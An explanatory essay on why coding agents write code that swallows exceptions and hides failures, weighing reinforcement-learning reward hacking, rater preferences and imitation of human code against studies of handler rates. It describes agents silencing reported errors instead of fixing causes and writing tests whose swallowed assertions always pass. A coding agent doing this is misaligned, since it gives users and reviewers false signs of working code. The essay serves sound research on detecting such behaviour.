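# Detecting coding agents that hide failures by swallowing exceptions

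## What it means to swallow an exception, and when doing so hides a failure

A program swallows an exception when it catches the signal of an error and carries on without repairing the cause or reporting the error to the rest of the program. Programmers did this long before language models wrote code. *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions* (Kery, Le Goues and Myers, 2016) found that 12% of the error handlers in a very large collection of public Java code were empty. The practice has drawn new attention because developers who use coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task, report that the resulting code tends to fail silently. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) suggests that training causes this by penalising a visible crash more heavily than a wrong answer. Two rival accounts are that the agents copy the habit from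 human code and that most of these handlers do no harm. Comparing these accounts requires a definition of swallowing and a way to tell when it matters.

### How exceptions work

A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that call one another. A checkout page might call a function that totals the basket, which calls a function that looks up a price, which sends a query to a database. Programmers call this chain of unfinished calls the call stack. When an operation cannot finish, it raises an exception, which means it stops and sends a signal up the stack instead of returning a result. The signal has a type, such as division by zero, and usually a message.

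The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* chapter explains how Python handles an exception. A programmer can put risky code in a "try" block, followed by one or more handlers that each name the type of exception they accept. (Python marks a handler with the word "except", Java and JavaScript with "catch".) If an exception occurs, Python skips the rest of the try block and runs the first handler whose type matches. The program then continues after the try block and its handlers. If no handler matches, the exception passes up to the calling function, then to that function's caller, and so on. If none of them handles it, the program stops and prints a traceback listing the calls that led to the failure.

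A handler can catch an exception without swallowing it. It can re-raise the exception so that callers can also respond to it, or raise a new one that describes the failure in terms of the operation the caller requested. Python can attach the original exception to the new one, so the traceback shows both.

Exception types form a hierarchy, and a handler for a general type also catches every type below it. A handler for a type near the root, such as Python's Exception, is called a broad handler. The Python documentation describes Exception as a wildcard that catches almost everything, and advises programmers to name specific types and let unexpected exceptions through. Kery and colleagues explain that broad handlers are dangerous because the programmer has one simple local failure in mind, but the handler also catches everything else that reaches the same point.

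### One function, five ways to handle failure

The following Python function reads the price of one item from a shop's database.

```python
def get_price(cursor, item_id):
    cursor.execute("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", (item_id,))
    return cursor.fetchone()[0]
```

A database query can fail because the connection drops, a fault that may pass within a second. It can also fail because somebody misspelled the table name "products" as "prodcuts", and then it will fail every time until somebody corrects the name. *PEP 249* (Lemburg, 1999), the standard interface between Python programs and databases, uses OperationalError for an unexpected disconnect and ProgrammingError for a missing table. Both descend from Exception, so a handler that catches Exception treats a brief network fault and a permanent bug alike.

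The function above has no handler. Four other versions put its two working lines in a try block and add one of these endings:

```python
# Narrow handler that re-raises with context
except OperationalError as err:
    raise PriceUnavailable(f"no price for item {item_id}") from err

# Empty handler
except Exception:
    pass

# Broad handler that returns a fallback value
except Exception:
    return 0

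# Broad handler that logs a warning and returns a fallback value
except Exception as err:
    log.warning("price lookup failed: %s", err)
    return 0
```

The table sets out what three parties see: the calling function, the tests, and the operator, meaning whoever keeps the shop's system running.

| Version | Caller | Tests | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handler | Drop: OperationalError. Misspelling: ProgrammingError. | Either fault stops the test with an error that identifies it. | A crash or error page, with a traceback to the cause. |
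| Narrow handler, re-raises | Drop: PriceUnavailable, with the original attached. Misspelling: ProgrammingError, untouched. | Either fault stops the test, unless the test expects PriceUnavailable. | Drop: a traceback naming the item and the lost connection. Misspelling: a traceback naming the missing table. |
| Empty handler | None, Python's "no value", for either fault. | An exact-price test fails for either fault without giving the cause; a test that only calls the function passes. | Nothing at the time of either fault; perhaps a puzzling error later. |
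| Broad handler, returns 0 | 0 for either fault. | An exact-price test fails for either fault; a test that the price is a number passes. | No error for either fault. Drop: a few orders at zero. Misspelling: every order at zero. |
| Broad handler, logs and returns 0 | 0 for either fault. | The same results as for the version that returns 0 silently. | The same orders at zero, with a warning line for each failed lookup. |

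Connections rarely drop during a test unless its writer has arranged for it, so a handler's response to a dropped connection often goes untested. Any test that queries a real database will catch the misspelling, but only if it checks for the right price.

The empty handler mostly moves the failure to a later part of the code. When the checkout multiplies None by a quantity, Python raises a new exception about None, away from the query and without mentioning the table. If the handler returns 0 instead, the multiplication succeeds, so Python raises no exception and the customer is charged nothing.

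Re-raising also has a weakness, because each layer that passes a failure along can strip out its cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, traces an outage to a backup provider whose free quota had run out. The provider's response included that reason, but an adapter wrapped it in a generic server error, a proxy never read the body of that error, and the client kept only a status code and a short phrase, so the explanation was lost.

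### When the caller cannot tell

Here, code conceals a failure when it reports success or returns an ordinary value after an operation has failed. The test is whether the caller can tell failure from a genuine result using only what the function returns or raises. An exception passes because nobody can mistake it for a price, but a returned 0 fails because a shop may list a free item. The None from the empty handler also fails. Under Lemburg's standard, a blank database field arrives as None too, so the caller cannot tell an item with no price set from a failed lookup.

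Parris proposes a related property, "failure truthfulness", which a system has when its observable outputs accurately represent its internal success or failure. In Parris's example of a violation, a function fails to save some data, writes "persist_failed" to a log, and then returns the status "ok".

A log line alone does not pass the test, as that function and the logging version of the price lookup both show. The calling code acts on the returned value immediately, while a person may not read the log until the next day, if at all. Kery and colleagues also find that logging does nothing to resolve a failure, though they consider it acceptable where the exception has no real consequence for the state of the program. They rate it above printing to the screen because it leaves a permanent record. That record helps whoever investigates the free orders, but it does not stop the checkout from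 accepting them.

A failure can also be hidden at any level above the one where it occurred. *When Errors Become Narratives* examines a system whose automatic checks reported "fail" when a rule was broken and "error" when the check itself crashed. The checks reported their own failures correctly, but the function that summarised them counted only "fail". It left crashed checks out of the total, and the audit printed "all invariants hold".

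A function can return None without hiding a failure if None has one documented meaning. Suppose get_price returns None when the shop does not stock the item, its documentation says so, and database errors still propagate as exceptions. The caller then knows what None means and can act on it. The database interface's fetchone works the same way, returning None when no rows remain and raising an exception if no query has produced a result set. A function could even catch the exception from a dropped connection and return None, provided that None always means "lookup failed" and callers know it.

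An optional return value can hide a failure when None can mean either that the lookup failed or that it found nothing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a sample coding guideline that marks such a function as "preferred". The function fetches a user's profile and returns None both when the database connection fails and when no such user exists. The two cases produce different log messages, but the caller can't tell them apart from the return value and might reasonably invite an existing customer to open a new account.

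Applying the test therefore requires some knowledge of the program. A reader who sees only the handler may not know whether 0 can be a real price in the shop. Parris accepts a similar limit, noting that some code is designed to continue after a failure.

### How agents work and how training scores them

A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, an ordinary program that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions the model's output specifies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) introduces the design of OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness runs a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply (summarised in InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals*, 2026). *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent from Microsoft Research with five tools, which read a file, write one, edit one, find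 files by name and run shell commands. The harness executes each call and returns the output to the model. A response with no tool call ends the session, and the harness collects the agent's changes to the code. An exception reaches the model as text, typically a traceback in the output of a test run.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. Kim and colleagues give the agent a description of a problem and a copy of the project, and keep the grading tests hidden. Some of those tests fail before the repair and should pass after it; others pass already and should go on passing. An attempt that passes them all earns 1, less a deduction if it runs long or half credit if it hits a budget limit, and any other attempt earns 0. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the training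 procedure compares each reward R with the rest of its group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If four of the eight attempts pass with full marks, the passing ones get an A of about +1 and the failing ones about −1. Training then makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing attempts less likely. The reward does not depend on how the code reads or on what it does in situations the tests don't create. If no hidden test drops the connection, a get_price that returns 0 when the connection drops gets the same reward as one that re-raises the exception.

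Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The US standards agency NIST, in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, describes it as models converging during RL on unintended solutions that earn high reward. Kim and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers obtaining hidden answers and tampering with the grading system. They record separately whether a behaviour was present and whether it was effective, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the score. An agent that deletes a check from a test file has attempted a hack, but if the harness restores that file before grading, the deletion does not affect the score.

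### Three things an agent may do

Complaints about agents and exceptions run together three behaviours that call for different evidence.

The most ordinary way for a coding agent to hide failures is to write product code that swallows errors. For example, a developer asks for a price lookup, and the agent writes one that returns 0 when the lookup fails. Nothing was broken beforehand, and no test has to be involved. The code causes problems later, for users and operators.

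An agent may also respond to a bug report by silencing the exception. Suppose the report is "checkout crashes, table not found", and the cause is a misspelled table name in a query. A broad handler around the query stops the crash but leaves the misspelling in place. Kim and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking, in which a broad handler "suppresses the very error the issue reports rather than fixing its cause". They don't count narrow handlers that suit the cause, especially where the project's own fix uses the same one.

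Security work on C and C++ offers a close parallel, though the symptom there is a crash from a memory error rather than an exception. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later, when another component read them. The agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on arrays still failed, and some inputs now passed the added check and produced wrong results without crashing. With OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, 81% of patches changed a function on the crashing call stack. For the 92 tasks where the developers' own repair was elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on that stack and passed the benchmark's check on the original crashing input. This suggests that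 agents often work from the symptom, although the evidence is indirect because a sound repair can also be on the stack.

The remaining behaviour concerns tests. In the one below, the only assertion (the statement that checks the result) sits inside a try block that ignores failure:

```python
def test_get_price():
    try:
        assert get_price(cursor, 7) == 12.50
    except Exception:
        pass
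```

A failed assertion in Python is itself an exception, so the handler swallows it and the test passes whatever get_price returns. Kim and colleagues treat such a test as a problem of honest reporting and do not count it as reward hacking by itself, because the agent's own tests almost never affect the grade. It can still mislead a reviewer who takes a passing test as evidence. *Rotten Green Tests* (2019) describes a similar defect in tests written by people, which pass even though their assertions never run. One remedy is to run the tests against a program that should fail them. In *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues had an agent write tests for existing programs and discarded any test that a dummy program could also pass.

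An evaluator can count all three behaviours without deciding what the model was trying to do. NIST takes this approach to cheating in evaluations, where the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. An evaluator can test the price lookup by cutting the connection, calling the function and checking whether it returns 0.

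## The view that reinforcement learning teaches agents to suppress errors

Testing can show that code hides a failure, but not why an agent wrote it that way. A popular explanation is that reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded such code. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this idea in an October post on X, writing that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He pointed to RL, but said he didn't know what the labs do during it, and ended with a joke petition for better rewards when exceptions occur.

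A follow-up post showed a function for dividing a by b that returned infinity for a large a "just to be sure". Karpathy explained in a Hacker News discussion that this code was an exaggerated joke, so it does not show what agents normally write. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* (2025), he described agents on a real project of his that kept adding try blocks for situations the project's assumptions ruled out.

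### What developers describe

People who hold this view complain about more than try blocks. They also object to redundant calls to hasattr, a Python function that checks whether an object has a given attribute, when the attribute should always be there. Default values for missing data are another common grievance:

```python
# Raises an exception if the configuration names no currency
currency = config["currency"]

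# Carries on in dollars
currency = config.get("currency", "USD")
```

If every shop must set a currency, the second version turns a configuration mistake into wrong prices. Python raises no exception for the code to swallow, but the code still hides the failure. One developer on Hacker News preferred the first version for required settings because the traceback shows what is missing. Another described a program, written with AI, that ran for 30 minutes without saving the response to any request because it lacked permission. It logged the errors but exited with a success code.

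DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reported similar behaviour in January 2026 after building more than 15 applications with five coding tools. It found that agents often add just enough error handling for an application to run end to end. In a journal application, when a request for an AI-written summary failed, the code logged the error in the browser's developer console while the screen kept showing "Generating…". In another case, the agent had used a placeholder key for an outside service, so the call failed and the user saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary. DAPLab concludes that agents prioritise runnable code over correct code, but does not attribute this to training.

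Companies that build agents also guard against the habit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that includes "No broad catches or silent defaults", and warns against "success-shaped fallbacks". Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) announces a model trained to write clean code, "not just code that passes tests", and lists fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks among the results. That wording fits the RL explanation well, but this is a product announcement, and Cognition does not describe an experiment that isolates the cause.

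### How passing tests could reward a swallowed exception

*DeepSWE*, the account of an openly released coding agent, describes an all-or-nothing reward much like the one Kim and colleagues use. Suppose two attempts at a task differ only in how they handle the failure of one operation. One lets the exception through, and the other swallows it and returns a fallback value. Let q be the chance that the operation fails during grading, and let d be the chance that the tests pass with the fallback value if it does fail.

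If the operation succeeds, the two attempts earn the same reward. If it fails, the attempt that lets the exception through earns 0, and the attempt that swallows it earns 1 with probability d. On average, then:

gain from swallowing = q × d

With q at 0.1 and d at 0.5, swallowing exceptions adds 0.05 to the expected reward, or five extra passes per hundred attempts. This calculation leaves out the harm to later users.

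A commenter called comex made much the same argument on Hacker News. Some attempts contain a bug that raises an exception but are close enough to correct that they give the right answer if a handler swallows it. In fully correct code, the operation seldom raises an exception during the tests, so the handler does no harm. The incentive may therefore be small, but it always favors adding the handler. comex called this "pure speculation" and suspected that code written by human beginners also contributed.

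The argument applies only to operations that fail during grading. Connections rarely drop then, but a query with a misspelled table name will fail. The test environment can also cause failures. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs, could fail spuriously because of the operating system or the Python version. If a call behaves differently between versions, a handler around it might let an otherwise sound attempt pass.

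Hiding the tests from a model does not remove the incentive to swallow exceptions. Over thousands of tasks, training can favour whatever code tends to pass, and an exception handler can help code pass a test the model has not seen.

The size of the incentive also depends on whether partial success is rewarded. A commenter on Hacker News gave the example of a program that processes a set of files and assumed that the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose there are 100 files, each with its own test, and the first file is malformed. A program that stops at the first exception passes no tests and gets a reward of 0, while one that swallows the exception and skips the bad file passes 99 and gets 0.99. Under the all-or-nothing reward of *DeepSWE*, both programs get 0.

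### From reward to habit

The group-relative formula turns these rewards into training updates. Together AI reports that each *DeepSWE* training step ran 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, the same group size that Kim and colleagues used.

Here is a stylised example, with invented numbers. Eight attempts at the price lookup all misspell the table name. Three of them swallow the exception and return 0, and the tests check only that the function returns a number, so these three pass. The other five let the exception through and fail. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. The formula then gives:

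passing attempts: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

failing attempts: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

The reward applies to a whole attempt, so training reinforces the handlers in the three passing attempts along with the rest of their text. The update does not identify the handler as the reason for the pass, and it does not favour attempts that fix the fault over attempts that hide it. If two of the five failing attempts had corrected the table name and passed, all five passing attempts would have received the same +0.77.

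Two further conditions must hold before this produces the behaviour that developers complain about. The model must already write some of these handlers during training, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. The habit must also carry over from graded tasks to ordinary requests, which no test grades. This is plausible because the same trained model answers both, but it does not follow from the arithmetic, since a model could instead learn to write such handlers only in tasks that resemble its training.

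### When swallowing stops paying

So far the calculation has assumed that an attempt always fails if it lets the exception through. Sometimes it passes. An agent that runs its own code before submitting may see the traceback, find the misspelling and correct it, whereas a handler would have hidden the clue. A grading test may also require an exception. Let c be the chance that an attempt passes after letting the exception through, and let q now include faults that the agent could still repair before grading. The gain becomes:

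gain from swallowing = q × (d − c)

Swallowing exceptions lowers the expected reward whenever c is greater than d. The table applies this condition to groups of eight attempts, three of which swallow exceptions. The numbers are again invented.

| What happens in grading | Update for the three that swallow | Update for the five that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The table name is wrong; tests check only that a number comes back | Pass: +1.29 | Fail: −0.77 |
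| The table name is wrong; tests check the exact price; no attempt repairs it | Fail: 0 | Fail: 0 |
| The same tests; one agent reads the traceback and repairs the name | Fail: −0.38 | One passes: +2.65. Four fail: −0.38 |
| The table name is right; a test cuts the connection and requires an exception | Fail: −1.29 | Pass: +0.77 |

Checking the exact price removes the reward for returning 0, but doesn't by itself discourage the agent from writing the handler. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the update is zero. Training discourages swallowing the exception only when another attempt in the group earns a higher reward. Tests that cut the connection and require an exception create that difference in reward directly, and in the table they exactly reverse the original incentive.

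Such tests are practical to write, so error handling is easier to score than some other qualities of code. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives documentation as an example of something that automatic scoring measures badly, and suggests that RL on such scores may favour tasks that can be graded automatically. By that reasoning, RL discourages code that fails openly mainly because test suites seldom check for it.

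Developers can also add a penalty for poor code. Cosine, which trains coding agents, checks each edit for correctness, grades its quality and combines the two in the final reward. If the quality grade deducts 0.1 for a needless handler, the penalty outweighs the 0.05 gain in the earlier example. The penalty works only if the grader notices the handler. A language model may be too lenient, since Parris reports that one marked many checks as passed that a rule-based scanner had marked as failed.

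### Human raters as the source of the reward

The arithmetic above concerns rewards from tests. Karpathy mentions RL rewards in his post without specifying who or what assigns them, and on Hacker News some readers blamed tests while others blamed human raters. Parris, who proposed the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis in April 2026, mainly blames the raters. The hypothesis concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the kinds they prefer. A rater who runs a program sees a crash at once but may not notice a wrong return value. Parris argues that repeated judgements of this kind push models towards "the appearance of correctness under the conditions most likely to be evaluated".

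The same formula applies here if d is the chance that the rater accepts the fallback value. d could be high for a casual rater looking at a plausible number, because a person has to know or work out the right answer, while a test suite can check thousands of values exactly.

Raters can also reward a handler that never runs. A try block may look careful to a rater who reads the code, so it can raise the attempt's reward even when q is zero. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the people who judge model outputs regard defensive programming as correct. Tests, however, measure only what the code does when it runs. The rater account therefore better explains Karpathy's complaint about "infinitesimally likely" exceptions, since a fault that almost never occurs will almost never affect a test result.

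The two accounts overlap, since Parris also mentions scripts that earn credit by running to completion in a simple sandbox (an isolated environment for executing code), and a single model may receive both kinds of training. The accounts still call for different remedies. Tests that create failures would correct a reward based on tests but do little about raters who like seeing a try block.

Some developers think error suppression can be explained without a training incentive. In *A Language For Agents* (2026), Ronacher agrees that agents try to catch every exception they can, but thinks this makes sense given how little information programs provide about how they can fail. A Python function need not declare which exceptions it may raise, so an agent reading one file often cannot tell which exceptions could come from the functions it calls. Ronacher mentions RL only as a possible remedy, and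 doubts how much it would help.

### What the view predicts

If RL teaches agents to swallow exceptions, a model should do it more often after RL than before, given the same tasks and instructions. Parris proposes comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a version trained on human feedback. A difference would support the hypothesis, but if the later version had also been rewarded for passing tests, the comparison could not show which kind of training was responsible. Telling them apart requires comparing copies of the model saved immediately before and after each kind of training, which offers the most direct evidence about the cause.

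In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes RL on automatically verifiable rewards as that year's major new stage of training. If rewards from tests are responsible for the habit, models that received much more of this training should swallow more exceptions than their predecessors, unless their developers also improved the tests or penalised swallowing exceptions. If human raters are responsible, earlier models trained on human feedback should already have swallowed exceptions often.

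The strength of the tests should also matter. A researcher could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, grading one with tests that accept any number and the other with tests that check exact values and deliberately cause failures. The test-based account predicts that the first copy will swallow more exceptions, and that the habit will grow fastest around operations that often fail during training, such as calls to a missing package or a blocked network. An equal rise around operations that never fail would suggest that raters or some other influence contributed.

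Finally, if this view is right, agents should swallow exceptions more often than human programmers do on comparable work. Parris's comparison of AI-attributed and human-written files suggests that they do. This is a weaker test of the cause, because a model could exceed the human average even if RL had no effect, for instance by imitating beginners' tutorials more often than production code.

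## The view that agents repeat a human habit

Agents could learn to write the same handlers by imitation, without being rewarded for them. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes public code, and developers apply RL only afterwards. Public code contains millions of handlers that swallow exceptions, so a model that predicts such code well should write them too. comex treated beginners' code as a contributing cause, whereas on the copying view human code is the main cause. Studies of public code suggest that beginners are not the only people who write such handlers.

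### From public code to a model's output

In this first stage, training penalizes the model by −log p for each piece of text, where p is the probability the model assigned to that piece coming next. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers in some situation log the exception in 50% of handlers, re-raise it in 30% and leave the handler empty in 20%. An ideal predictor would assign the same probabilities, so 20% of the handlers it generated would be empty.

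Whoever runs the model can alter these proportions with a setting called temperature, T:

new probability of option i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all options)

A temperature below 1 makes the most common option more likely. At T = 0.5, logging rises from 50% to about 66% and the empty handler falls from 20% to about 11%. Where most programmers leave the handler empty, the same setting would make empty handlers even more common. So even a model that had learned human habits perfectly might write empty handlers more or less often than programmers do.

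The surrounding code also matters. Kery and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs of Java handlers by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Handlers from different projects were 7% similar on average, those from the same project 18%, and those from the same file 65%. Programmers evidently repeat themselves within a file, so a model can predict the next handler better by repeating the previous one. An agent that copies earlier handlers would write more empty ones in a file that already has many.

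Public text also contains mixed advice about handlers. Santos (2019), in *A Study of JavaScript Error Handling*, compared eight guides and found one that recommends logging an error and doing nothing else. Python's documentation warns that a bare "except", which names no exception type, is "almost never a good idea". Columbia CTL's *A Reminder Not to Use Bare except Statements in Python* quotes that warning and then shows a bare "except" that the post's author wrote in 2015. Training on such a page exposes a model to both the habit and the objection to it.

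### How often people swallow exceptions

The largest of these counts covers 12,254,679 handlers in nearly eight million Java repositories on GitHub. Kery and colleagues found that 12.4% of these handlers were empty, another 10% only printed the stack trace, and at least 10% only wrote to a log. All of these handlers, about a third of the total, swallow the exception. A further 5% contained only a return statement. Half of the values that handlers returned were false or null, which a caller can mistake for an ordinary negative result.

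Nakshatri, Hegde and Thandra presented a similar study at the same 2016 conference and found a higher figure. According to Java Code Geeks' *Ignore Checked Exceptions, All the Cool Devs Are Doing It*, 20% of the 6,172,462 GitHub handlers they examined were empty. In *Java Exception Handling*, a review of the study, Wilson (2016) adds that the most common handler logged the error without trying to recover from it.

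Broad handlers are more common than empty ones. Kery and colleagues found that 26% of the exception types named in handlers were Exception. Asaduzzaman and colleagues searched 274,000 GitHub projects for five bad practices and found generic handlers most often, followed by empty blocks (*How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?*, 2016). They report the number of occurrences but not the share of handlers affected.

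Popular, actively developed projects show the same habits. In *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, de Pádua and Shang (2017) examined nine Java and seven C# projects chosen for their popularity and number of contributors. They used a tool that traces which exceptions the guarded code can raise. Across projects, a median of 31.9% of handlers caught a generic type, and a median of 24.6% were over-catches, meaning that their type was wider than the exceptions the code could raise.

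They describe empty handlers as rare only because they count a pattern as prevalent when its median exceeds 20%. The share of empty handlers had a median of about 9% and ranged from 2.6% in Hadoop YARN, which manages clusters of computers, to 31.2% in Eclipse JDT Core, part of a programming tool. Across all 11,797 handlers, 11.5% were empty, close to the figure for GitHub as a whole, though more than a third of the empty ones came from Eclipse JDT Core.

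The same data are relevant to Karpathy's complaint about handlers for errors that almost never happen. In the median project, 28% of handlers could not catch any exception that the tool identified as possible in the guarded code. Some of these handlers may be useful, because the tool relied partly on documentation and would have missed undocumented exceptions. Even so, the figure suggests that people also guard against failures that cannot occur.

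*Trends on empty exception handlers for Java open source libraries* (Nogueira, Ribeiro and Zenha-Rela, 2017) followed empty handlers through successive releases. In most of the programs, the share of handlers that were empty fell between the first release and the last. Programmers often kept an empty handler and added a comment to it.

| Study | Code examined | Unit of counting | Empty handlers | Broad handlers |
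|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kery and colleagues, 2016 | Java, nearly 8 million GitHub repositories, without tests | 12,254,679 handlers | 12.4% | 26% of caught types are Exception |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, 2016, reported by Java Code Geeks | Java, GitHub | 6,172,462 handlers | 20% | 78% of methods that catch Exception catch none of its subtypes |
| Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2016 | Java, 274,000 GitHub projects | Occurrences, with no rate | Second most frequent bad practice | Most frequent bad practice |
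| de Pádua and Shang, 2017 | Nine Java and seven C# projects | Median of project rates, 11,797 handlers in all | About 9% | 31.9% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, 2017 | Java programs, several releases of each | Share of handlers in each release | Falling in most programs | No figure |
| Santos, 2019 | JavaScript, 179 popular GitHub projects | 37,528 try-catch handlers | 22.4% | No equivalent, since JavaScript handlers name no type |

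All of this code predates today's coding agents, so the figures may not describe what people write now.

### Why the figures differ

The rates vary partly because the researchers sampled different kinds of projects. GitHub holds both large shared projects and student homework, whereas de Pádua and Shang selected popular projects. If maintainers remove empty handlers over time, as the release histories suggest, popular projects should have fewer of them, but the rates for Eclipse JDT Core and popular JavaScript projects show that this isn't always true.

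Two studies of Java on GitHub used the same mining tool, but Kery and colleagues found that 12.4% of exception handlers were empty, while Nakshatri and colleagues found 20%. Differences in population do not obviously explain the gap. Kery and colleagues left out about four million try blocks in test code, where swallowing an exception can be acceptable, but more than 40% of the handlers in those blocks would have to be empty for them alone to raise the figure to 20%. The two studies must also have selected their code differently, since Nakshatri and colleagues counted only half as many handlers in total. It seems safest to treat the two figures as a range.

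The definition of an empty handler affects the result too. The data that Kery and colleagues used had lost all comments, so their count treats these two Java handlers alike:

```java
catch (IOException e) { }

catch (IOException e) {
    // The file is optional, so carry on without it
}
```

A reviewer would probably accept the second handler if the comment is true. Adding such a comment to an empty handler does not lower the share of empty handlers in this kind of count.

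Including handlers that only print or log makes a bigger difference, raising Kery and colleagues' figure from 12% for empty handlers alone to about a third. A study that reports only empty handlers therefore cannot serve as a baseline for one that reports swallowed exceptions.

Some published rates measure something other than swallowing. The most common pattern in the study by de Pádua and Shang, with a median of 40.8%, is the "unhandled exception", where a handler misses some of the exceptions that the guarded code can raise. The missed exceptions pass up to the caller rather than being swallowed. They also examined 22,855 "throws" declarations, in which a Java method lists the exceptions it may pass to its caller. Between 0.6% and 14% of these, depending on the project, named a generic type. Such a declaration gives the caller little information about what might go wrong, but it does not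 hide a failure.

Their median of 31.9% for broad handlers also combines two languages with very different results. The median was 17.6% in the Java projects and about three-quarters in the C# projects. The combined figure is not typical of either language, since every C# project was above it but only one Java project was.

Secondary accounts can also change a figure. Wilson's review says that most programmers (84%) catch Exception or its parent type Throwable instead of any subtype. Java Code Geeks reports the narrower finding that 84% of the methods that caught Throwable caught none of its subtypes. That does not mean that 84% of handlers are broad. Kery and colleagues found 26%, which is a better estimate for Java.

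### Why people write them

Java programmers have an unusual reason to write exception handlers they do not want. Some Java exceptions are "checked", which means the compiler rejects the program unless a method either catches or declares them. A database error is one example, so a programmer who calls a function that reads a price from a database may have to catch or declare that error before the program will compile.

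Programming tools have made it easy to satisfy the compiler without handling the error. According to Kery and colleagues, the default handler inserted by popular editors such as Eclipse prints the stack trace under a reminder to finish the job. It looks roughly like this:

```java
try {
    price = readPrice(itemId);
} catch (SQLException e) {
    // TODO: handle this error
    e.printStackTrace();
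}
```

If nobody finishes the handler, the program prints the error and continues with the price's previous value. Kery and colleagues suggest that many handlers that only print a stack trace were left unfinished in this way. Java Code Geeks reports that Nakshatri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that programmers seem to give exception handling low priority or write it only when the language requires it.

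Compiler requirements cannot be the whole explanation, because people also write empty handlers in languages that do not require any. C# has no checked exceptions, yet when the handlers in de Pádua and Shang's study are pooled, 14.6% are empty in C# and 10.8% in Java. JavaScript has no checked exceptions either, and its rate is the highest in the table. Checked exceptions may increase the number of handlers in Java more than the share that are empty. They may also make handlers narrower. De Pádua and Shang note that when the compiler requires a handler, Java editors suggest the specific type to catch, which could explain why broad handlers are so much rarer in Java than in C#.

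Programmers also find it hard to know what to catch. Kery and colleagues found thousands of specialised exception types that rarely occur, while Exception is easy to remember and covers them all. When they read 50 handlers that caught Exception, the most common situation was a call to a web server or database, where the programmer used one handler for every possible failure. Java has let programmers list several types in one handler since 2011, but only 0.2% of handlers used this feature.

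Developers often get little help from documentation. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) cites earlier work that found exception handling much better documented in libraries (15%) than in applications (2%). It also cites studies in which developers said exception handling was hard to learn and tended to avoid or misuse it. Ronacher explains agents' behavior in much the same way. If that explanation is right, agents might swallow exceptions because they face the same difficulty as people, not because they have copied people's habits.

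Careless handlers also survive because programmers seldom test them. *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior* (Marcilio and Furia, 2021) found that only 13% of the tests in 1,157 Java projects exercised exceptional behaviour. Weak tests are therefore part of both explanations of agents' habits, because with weak tests a swallowed exception may earn reward during RL, and swallowed exceptions accumulate in the code models learn from.

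Experience does not seem to rid developers of the habit. Asaduzzaman and colleagues sorted developers into five groups by the number of changes they had contributed, and the most experienced group ranked highest on most of the bad practices. They do not report how many handlers each group wrote, so experts may rank highest partly because they write more code. Still, the finding weakens the idea that a model could have learned the habit only from beginners.

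How often programmers ignore errors also depends on what happens when an error goes unhandled. Santos found that they ignored errors more often in JavaScript projects for web pages than in standalone programs. In a web page, an unhandled error usually appears only in a developer console that users never open, while a standalone program crashes.

### The missing baseline for Python and TypeScript

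Most of these figures describe Java and C#, whereas most measurements of agent code cover Python, JavaScript and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with declared types). *CatchAll* (2026) notes that the Java ecosystem "has received particular attention", and *Exception Miner* (Souza, Alves and colleagues, 2024) says that most research on these patterns focuses on Java.

JavaScript has the best evidence of the three. Besides the 22.4% of try-catch handlers that were empty, Santos found that 15.5% contained code but never used the error they caught. Those handlers might return a fallback value or do something more helpful. JavaScript programs also often handle errors in callbacks, functions that run when an operation finishes and may receive an error as an argument. With callbacks and other mechanisms included, 8.2% of handlers were empty. The human baseline for comparing agent code with these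 projects could therefore be 22% or 8%, depending on what counts as a handler.

Souza and colleagues searched 11 multi-language projects and found 924 problematic patterns in Python, 1,151 in TypeScript and 4,859 in Java. They conclude that the patterns occur more often in Java, but they do not report how many handlers each language had, so rates per handler cannot be calculated. They also used a different list of patterns for each language, and a single project, Airbyte, supplied 760 of the 924 Python cases.

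*Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined test runs of 25 Python systems and found that 21.4% of the executed methods raised an exception at least once. In the median method of that group, about one call in ten raised an exception. These results show that exceptions are normal when Python code runs, but they do not show how many handlers swallow them.

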